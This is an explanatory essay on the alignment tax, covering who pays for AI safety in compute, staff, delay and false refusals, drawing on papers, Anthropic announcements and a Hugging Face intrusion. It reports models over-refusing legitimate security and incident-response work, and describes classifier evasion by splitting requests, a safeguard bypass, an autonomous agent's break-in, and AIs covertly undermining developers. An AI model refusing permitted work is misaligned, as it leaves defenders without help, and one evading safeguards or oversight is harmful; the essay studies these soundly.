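# Who bears the alignment tax and who can avoid paying it

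## What the alignment tax is and the parties it can fall on

An AI system is aligned, in the simplest sense, when it tries to do what the people it works for want. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first train a model to predict text and then train it again to follow instructions, avoid making things up and decline some requests. Many also add separate filters to the finished product. The alignment tax is the extra money and time spent on alignment, plus any usefulness lost, compared with building the same system without it.

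Developers bear the alignment tax in computing power, staff and delay. Users bear it when a model refuses a legitimate request or has to stop and ask before acting. Some people avoid most or all of the tax by downloading a model that its developer has published and running it without the filters, retraining it until it stops refusing, or buying from a company that spent less on safety. The easier it is to avoid the tax in these ways, the harder it becomes for a company to keep a costly safety promise that the law doesn't require.

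The entry on "alignment tax" at LessWrong, a forum that carries much of the writing on AI alignment, points out that the word "tax" can mislead because the cost includes developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. Unlike an ordinary tax, it is not collected by any authority, and a developer who skips it owes nothing unless a law or contract creates an obligation.

The same entry describes two limiting cases. If there is no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is at its maximum, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no useful system. Real systems presumably fall in between, where it starts to matter who can avoid the tax.

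### From a forecast of delay to a measured loss

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the phrase. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, argued that aligning an advanced AI takes longer because it requires extra code and testing and developers can't always take the fastest route. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) He compared two imagined projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other takes every shortcut. He proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two extra years, whichever was less. He relied largely on analogies with other engineering, such as NASA software that was almost free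 of bugs and cost 100 times as much per line, so the 50% is a judgment about how hard projects usually go rather than a measurement.

The earliest use of "alignment tax" recorded in Wiktionary is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the notion to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. The tax was the gap between the two, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

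Christiano saw two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. Companies and governments can pay it, accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is aligned. Researchers can also reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* distinguishes between persuading individual actors to pay and coordinating so that a whole group pays together. In a comment on Christiano's post about the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah accordingly classed part of AI policy as improving the ability to pay. Reducing the tax also makes it easier to pay, since a smaller tax requires less willpower and coordination.

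By 2021 researchers were measuring the tax as lost capability. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested a very light form of alignment, a prompt placed before the user's text. The prompt was 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers gave models of many sizes the same tests with and without it. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them. The two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that hardly varied with model size. Askell and colleagues added that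 these results did not show that heavier interventions would cause no loss of capability.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tested a heavier method. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and trained it on example answers written by hired labelers. Labelers then ranked competing answers, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that the second would score its answers highly. Labelers strongly preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's. But its scores dropped on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and the paper called this drop an alignment tax.

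"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" found that most of the loss was avoidable. Mixing in further training on GPT-3's original kind of text reduced the loss on every affected test, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of a passage. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. The paper was concerned about the tax because it gives people an incentive to use models that are more capable but unaligned, a concern that is central to the rest of this subject.

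The argument about incentives has held up better than either set of numbers. Both sets come from models that are now several generations old, and a benchmark drop from 2022 is poor evidence of how large the tax is today.

### Three taxes and some arithmetic

Benchmark scores measure only part of the alignment tax. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that built InstructGPT, divides it into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

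- A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model: researchers' time, computing, pay for the people who give feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release.

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had drawn similar distinctions for a system facing rivals, which can lose on performance, cost or date. Which of these matters depends on the contest. If a single early lead would decide everything, Kokotajlo noted, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. In a slow contest for customers, that delay would matter little, and price and quality would decide the outcome.

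Leike puts a performance tax in terms of money by asking how much extra computing it takes to recover the lost performance. If the aligned model needs T% more computing at the time of use to match the unaligned model's performance on a task, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computing is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the best. A model that always has to run best-of-2 does twice the work for each task, so the tax is 100%.

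Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% and gets a tax of 40%, but this counts all four answers as extra, when the unaligned model would have written one of them anyway. Counting only the three extra answers, as in the best-of-2 case, gives a tax of 3 × 10%, or 30%. The slip does not affect his point that a large increase in computing on a few tasks can average out to a moderate tax overall.

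The measure only works for losses that more computing can repair. Generating more answers, for example, does little for someone whose request a filter has blocked.

Leike's rough guess for the development tax is that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. If Leike's guess is anywhere near right, most of the money went to people and data. He also thinks that most of the development tax does not depend on model size, so in principle it becomes a smaller share of development cost as models grow, though in practice developers assign larger teams to larger models.

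Collecting prompts, answers and rankings, then training and testing, took about nine months for GPT-3. Later, with data and code to reuse, OpenAI could get a fairly good model in three months. Leike does not expect that trend to hold indefinitely. Once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, the old methods will no longer be enough, and developers will have to spend time building new ones.

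These taxes discourage alignment even where a company has no competitors, because a weaker product is worth less to customers and a delayed one earns nothing until it launches. Competition adds to the discouragement because customers who miss a capability can move to a rival. This may have happened when OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than other image generators had.

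A much higher tax may be tolerable when a company isn't selling the AI's work. Leike's example is AI systems that do alignment research. If this research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a tax of 1,000% would add another 10%, for a total of 11%. A company could afford that, even though it could not charge customers eleven times the going rate.

### Following intentions and refusing them

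People in the field use the word "alignment" for two different properties, doing what a user intends and refusing part of what a user intends. In Christiano's sense, an aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants, where the principal is whoever the system acts for. With a safeguard against misuse, by contrast, the model or a filter around it refuses when the user wants help with a weapon or a fraud.

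InstructGPT shows how much following a user's intentions can differ from avoiding harm. Ouyang and colleagues trained it to follow intentions and let it give harmful or dishonest answers when a user asked for them. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The researchers concluded that a model that follows intentions better is also easier to misuse. Progress on alignment in this narrow sense therefore increases the need for safeguards.

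Askell and colleagues define alignment differently. They call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and a harmless AI politely refuses when someone asks for help building a bomb. They acknowledge that being helpful to the user will sometimes conflict with being harmless to everyone else. Part of the disagreement over definitions goes away if the developer also counts as a principal, because a model that refuses as its developer intended is then aligned with the developer, though not with the user. Askell and colleagues' prompt contained no examples of refusal, so the small tax they measured is little evidence of how large a tax refusals impose.

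It makes sense to count both alignment training and misuse filters when asking who bears the alignment tax, because both have drawbacks and either can put customers off. Leike likewise treats content restrictions as a possible performance tax, for instance when a model refuses legitimate uses. But people have very different reasons to avoid the two. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For users like these, alignment with their own intentions was a benefit, in effect a negative tax, so they would seem to have little reason to undo it. They would have more reason to try to get around refusals.

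This is why much of the evidence on avoidance concerns safeguards against misuse. Someone who retrains a model to stop it refusing still wants it to follow instructions, probably more than most users do. Such cases show that people will remove limits on what they can ask for, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone would accept a model that doesn't try to do what its principals intend. A developer in a hurry could have an incentive to risk this by checking less with the kind of system Yudkowsky was writing about, where checking that the AI does what its makers want is slow and expensive.

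### Who can end up with the bill

Ouyang and colleagues list those with a stake in how a model behaves: the developer that trains it, the business customers who build products with it, the end users of those products, and third parties, meaning the broader population it may affect directly or indirectly.

The interests of business customers and end users can diverge even when nobody means any harm. A business customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people don't necessarily want. A safeguard against this would cost the business customer revenue but might cost the end user nothing.

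Third parties receive much of the benefit of safeguards against misuse but have no say in whether anyone buys them, and they suffer losses mainly when somebody else has avoided paying for them. For example, someone who loses their savings to a fraudster's AI-written messages never chose the model, paid for it or agreed to its terms of use.

How the tax falls on these parties depends a good deal on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and change. Ouyang and colleagues explain that hosting lets the provider restrict uses, watch for misuse, cut off people who abuse the system and cap the number of requests. Each of these measures costs the provider money and inconveniences some users. They write that harmful uses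 of an openly released model are difficult to limit without proper regulation.

But they do not present hosting as the obviously better choice. It reduces transparency and concentrates power, because the provider decides which uses to allow. Confining models to the few organisations able to train them would be worse in another way, since most people would have no access to the technology.

The party that first pays a cost may not be the one that ends up bearing it. Economists call the final distribution of a tax its incidence. For example, a shop pays sales tax to the government, but its customers may bear most of it through higher prices.

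Suppose the provider of a hosted model adds a classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and this raises the provider's computing bill by 5%. The provider pays first. It can then absorb the cost or raise its price to business customers, who can raise theirs to end users. Losses can also pass from end users back to the developer. When the classifier blocks a legitimate request, the end user loses first and may lose an afternoon's work. If she then cancels her subscription, the developer bears part of the loss. How the burden is finally divided depends on how easily each side can go elsewhere. Switching can be very easy for anyone with the hardware and skill to run an open-weight model.

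## What developers pay in compute, staff and delay

Researchers have published many figures on the capability models lose to alignment, because they can measure it on small models with public tests. Companies publish much less about what they spend on staff and security.

### Capability lost in training

InstructGPT lost points on reading and translation in 2022. A similar loss now concerns reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer trains a model to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a public reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times.

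They did this separately with two sets of answers. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, each answer is a short stock thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, which comes from earlier research, the answers begin with long reasoning. The researchers measured reasoning with mathematics problems (AIME24 and MATH500) and doctoral-level science questions (GPQA). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful test questions that the model answered harmfully, according to a separate moderation model.

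| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training raised average accuracy by almost 23 points but also made the model far more likely to answer harmful questions. SafeChain halved the harmful score and lowered accuracy by 7 points, just under a third of the gain from reasoning training. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left accuracy lower than it was before reasoning training.

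These numbers are rough. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point drop with SafeChain amounts to three problems. The tax also varied a lot between models. On GPQA, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only one point with SafeChain, but its harmful score also fell less, from 50.7 to 42.1. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points, and its harmful score rose slightly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so they resembled what it would have written anyway.

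The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips. Once the data exists, training a model of this size takes very little compute, and nearly all of the alignment tax is lost accuracy.

Huang and colleagues trained only on safety data at this stage, so nothing rewarded the model for keeping its ability to reason. Later researchers have tried to protect that ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one approach, which is to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest.

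Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead train on safety and reasoning problems together and correct each step where the two conflict. At every step the training algorithm computes a gradient for each goal, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters. Call these g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If their inner product g_s · g_r is negative, a step towards safety makes reasoning worse, and the method removes the part of g_s that points against g_r:

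corrected g_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

If the inner product is zero or positive, g_s stays as it is. The correction fully removes the conflict only when steps are very small, so some loss can still build up over a long training run. It also protects only the abilities needed to solve the reasoning problems.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the average on the five tests rose slightly. Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on 1,024 chips. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

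However, some of the tax moved to users in the form of false refusals. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused 4.7% of a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, and 47.7% after safety training. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced this to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. The good general scores seem to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, since the safety scores reported beside them match that version's. A developer who looked only at mathematics and coding would wrongly conclude that the tax had almost disappeared.

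Another approach starts earlier, during pretraining. Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of AI systems behaving badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models pick up the behavior described in their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. For one version, they added machine-written documents, amounting to about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to its developers' goals or, secretly, to its own.

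The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. On scenarios the researchers had held back when writing the documents, the figures were 40% and 6%. The difference remained after the usual later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With a prompt asking for good behavior, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents.

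Models trained on the extra documents scored two to four percentage points lower on capability tests. After all the training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven tests, the model that had seen the documents throughout averaged 45%, and two models that saw them only near the end averaged 47%. Each full run took about 20,000 H100 hours, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat runs to find out how much of the gap was chance. But a developer doesn't have to train a model from scratch. One of the late versions got the documents in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, under 0.2% of the total, and did almost as well on alignment after the later training. It chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had them throughout.

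These results don't show one tax falling from 31 points to 7 and then to 2, because the studies didn't all train for the same behavior. Huang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues taught models to refuse users, while Tice and colleagues taught them not to pursue goals of their own, which is closer to alignment in Christiano's sense. Their models were also small and only had to pick between two written options. The results suggest that much of the loss in *Safety Tax* came from a crude method, and that a developer willing to put more work into training can avoid most of it. Measuring the tax on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) would require scores for the same model with and without its alignment training.

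### Computing at every request

A developer pays for alignment training once per model but pays for a classifier every time someone uses the product. Anthropic has published figures for two generations of one classifier system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They used a language model to turn the list into many example requests and answers, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the incoming request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

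In a test with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around the model's refusals, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a second generation that uses much less compute. The first generation checked questions and answers separately, so an attacker could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked innocent. The new classifier reads the whole exchange together, which takes more compute. To limit how often it runs, a much lighter check based on the model's own internal activity screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. This takes about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. The system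 adds roughly 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

For a company that spends $100 million a year on running its models, the computing part of the tax would fall from $23.7 million to about $1 million. The two refusal figures aren't quite comparable, since the first is an increase and the second is a rate, and all of these numbers come from the company that sells the product. Even so, a reduction this large in about a year is good evidence that this cost can fall quickly once engineers work on it.

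The total cost may not fall with the running cost of classifiers, because stronger models need stronger filters. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause came less than a year after Anthropic cut the running cost of its classifiers to about 1%.

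There is little public information on how much compute classifiers use across the industry. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their compute and have an auditor check it. Its made-up example of such a disclosure assigns 19% of compute to serving customers, 4% to safeguard classifiers, 4% to non-capabilities research, and 64% to capabilities research. In that example, classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers, which is close to the overhead of Anthropic's first generation of classifiers. Because the figures are invented, they are weak evidence of how much compute any company actually uses for classifiers.

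### Staff, testing and security

Leike thought that people and data, rather than computing, made up most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT. Anthropic's recent staff moves suggest that people are still a large part of it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, with no end date. They came mainly from the teams that handle pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), reinforcement learning and running finished models. The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

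When a company moves staff to alignment work, it pays their salaries and also loses the work they would have done to make the next model more capable or cheaper to run. It's hard to say how much this slows their original teams without knowing how big those teams were. Some of the alignment work may also pay for itself, since engineers who make a classifier cheaper to run lower the company's costs.

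Testing also takes staff time. According to Johnson, Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to its models. They come from METR, which measures what AI systems can do; SecureBio, a biosecurity organization; and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's staff have to support them and deal with what they find. Giving outsiders that much access probably also makes security harder.

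Anyone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it without the developer's filters. Anthropic has tightened its internal security to make this harder, and gave weight security as one of the two main reasons for delaying its next model. This may not all belong in the alignment tax, because even a company with no interest in safety would want to stop competitors from copying an expensive product. The tax includes only the security that a developer wouldn't have paid for on commercial grounds, and outsiders can't reliably tell how much that is.

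### Six weeks of delay

The clearest recent example of a developer accepting delays comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026), which describes several that Anthropic had accepted or was about to accept.

- The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment.
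- It paused general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, until its misuse classifiers improve.
- It held back full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable.

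News reports conflated some of these. Johnson, for example, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but they apply to the start of training for a model that does not exist yet. The release pause has no fixed length. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on pretraining, in which Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company may extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

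Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If each week of delay shortens a company's lead by a week, six weeks would use up 69% of a two-month lead, 46% of a three-month lead and about a third of a four-month lead. Amodei also said US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks would use up 12% to 23% of a lead of that size.

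A company that postpones a training run by a week probably loses less than a week of its lead, because it still has its researchers and chips. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six-week delay on the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. One reply was that somebody would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. Another reader pointed out separately that the company was also making other sacrifices, including the staff moves. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay held Anthropic back, because that depends on what it would otherwise have done with its chips in December.

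Lifland (2026) gives a much smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 3% of a three-month lead. The main assumption is that the rest of the company's research and development continues. Researchers can presumably keep testing ideas at a smaller scale during the six weeks, and the delayed run benefits from what they learn. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay to dangerous capabilities.

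The estimate also comes from forecasters who expect very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If AI already speeds up research that much, a company can lose more by going without its newest model than by starting a training run late.

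The 14-day wait does better in the same forecasts, despite being a third as long, because it applies to each new frontier model, while a pretraining delay happens once. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, which in the model would delay these milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland describes as generous.

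Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that the effect is modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

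The forecast of 2 to 3 days is for how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive, whereas a customer who wanted the next model in the spring may have to wait the full six weeks. Anthropic could therefore lose a good deal of business without slowing the arrival of dangerous AI by much. The stated purpose of the six-week delay was to have better security and alignment in place before training began. The forecast doesn't measure that benefit, and nobody outside the company has much evidence yet on whether six weeks is enough to achieve it.

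Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had started trading earlier that month, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since Amodei also called for legislation that would bind competitors, but the rise is consistent with a company getting back part of what it spends on safety. Amodei argues that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and that rivals become interested in copying them once candidates start turning those rivals down. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Both claims could be true if the company recovers some of the cost later.

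### Paying only where it matters

A company can limit the cost of expensive safety measures by saving them for the small number of actions that could lead to a catastrophe. This is one reply to the common objection that a company that pays for such measures will lose to one that doesn't. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions that cost $1 each, and one of them is dangerous enough to deserve 100 times the usual spending. The company might have several other models check that action, or give it to a slower model that it has tested much more thoroughly. The total rises from $1,000 to $1,099, or about 10%. Leike averaged costs the same way for a model that needs several attempts on a few of its tasks.

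The version of Constitutional Classifiers that uses less compute shows that developers can, in practice, run a compute-intensive check on a small part of the traffic and a lighter check on the rest.

The total cost depends heavily on the share of actions that get the expensive treatment. If that share is 1% instead of 0.1%, the total almost doubles. The company also pays for false alarms, because it has to find the dangerous actions first. If a detector catches every dangerous action but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it flags about 11 actions in 1,000 instead of one. The total cost more than doubles, and about nine-tenths of the extra money goes on harmless actions. The increase stays within 20% only if the detector wrongly flags no more than about one harmless action in 1,000.

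The share also has to be measured by computing used, not by number of actions. Designing and training new AI models is an obvious candidate for extra care, but it involves long tasks that use a lot of computing. If the dangerous 0.1% of actions used 5% of the computing, using 100 times as much on them would make the total almost six times as large.

Missed dangers are a bigger problem than false alarms. A request for instructions on making a nerve agent is fairly easy to recognize. But an AI trying to undermine its developer could make small code changes that each look routine, and a system that screens for unusually risky actions might use little compute to check any of them.

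Companies can avoid part of this by limiting dangerous actions to a few places. A business protects its bank account by giving a few trusted people access and making everyone else ask them, so it doesn't have to guess which employees might steal. An AI developer could similarly let ordinary agents write code but allow only a heavily tested and monitored one to change the training system or access the weights. The developer then needs to know where serious damage is possible, which is easier than judging every action, though attackers and capable models may find routes that its engineers missed.

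This would work for classifiers, monitoring and extra checks, because a company can buy more or less of them for each task, but it wouldn't work for delay. While Anthropic holds back a model until its misuse classifiers improve, customers who wanted it for harmless work have to wait too.

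## What users pay in refusals, access checks and limits on autonomy

In a false refusal, a model or filter blocks a legitimate request, and the user loses whatever the answer was worth to them. The best evidence comes from computer security, because people who defend networks use the same code and vocabulary as people who attack them. An analyst who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart needs much the same explanation as a criminal who wants to write malware.

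### Refusals of legitimate security work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were for legitimate work, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 6.6%.

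The refusal rate varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points in a computer's settings), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, 18.9% about responding to an incident, and no requests about analyzing logs.

The models also refused more often when a request contained a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell": 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. But these rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained such a word, so most refusals must have had another trigger. Campbell and colleagues built a predictor that used a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning. Given one refused and one answered request, it picked out the refused one about 83% of the time. A predictor that used only the listed words and any claim of authority was right 57% of the time, where guessing would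 give 50%. Refusals seem to depend on how closely a request as a whole resembles a harmful one.

The models refused students more often when they explained that they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, a defending team or some other sign of authority, against 11.6% of the rest. The refusal rate reached 50% when a request had both a claim of authority and one of the listed words. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because people trying to trick them often pose as security researchers. When they rewrote the refused requests to leave out the claim, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop might have come from asking again, since a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

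This frustrates honest users, but a model that lifted its restrictions whenever someone claimed authority would offer little protection, because attackers can make the same claim. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and said it was for training a team. Nothing in the conversation could prove that purpose.

The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched the answers for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the program had found them in 50%. They therefore treat their rates as upper bounds. But the program agreed with the researchers on 80% of the answers, so it must have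 missed about 5 refusals as well as wrongly flagging about 35 answers. It flagged a far smaller share of the full set. If about 35% of the answers it flagged there were not refusals, and about 5% of those it didn't flag were, the errors would roughly cancel out and leave the overall rate near 12%. The malware figure is probably the one most at risk of being too high.

All three models date from 2024, but the problem seems to have persisted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of attack code. These are anecdotes, but the trend is easy to explain, because providers have more to lose from answering the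 wrong person as models get better at hacking.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

A test that only rewards refusing harmful requests would give its top score to a model that refused everything. Some tests therefore include harmless requests too. XSTest, for example, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* now marks the test as saturated, meaning that models score too well for it to distinguish between them. Models have largely stopped mistaking a question about how to "kill" a computer process for a threat. Security analysts' requests are harder to judge because the information they ask for really could help an attacker.

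Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a broader measure in *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026). Its Safety Index combines five evaluations and covers 56 models. One of the five tests whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

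The weighting makes it harder to tell how often a model refuses harmless requests. Suppose the score were an average in which refusals of harmful requests counted double. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, and so would a model that refused 90% and answered 88%. The first would refuse harmless requests two and a half times as often, so a buyer who cares about false refusals needs to see the two rates separately.

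Artificial Analysis also limited this first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. That makes the scoring less open to dispute but leaves out most of the gray area where security professionals work. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a malware analyst could rely on the model.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a false refusal during an emergency. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on a machine that processes uploads. It then gained wider control, collected passwords and keys, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

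The attacker left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI agents to go through it, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

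Hugging Face did not name the hosted models in July but later identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In June, the US government had temporarily blocked distribution of Fable 5 after reports of a way to bypass its cyber safeguards, so Anthropic had good reason to keep those safeguards strict.

The company advised defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it, and it told the providers about its experience. But it wrote that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

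Others did draw such an argument from it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, as saying there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack, and that open models let them work without asking permission. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models because his business is built around them, but his company's experience does support the narrower point that defenders need such tools in an emergency.

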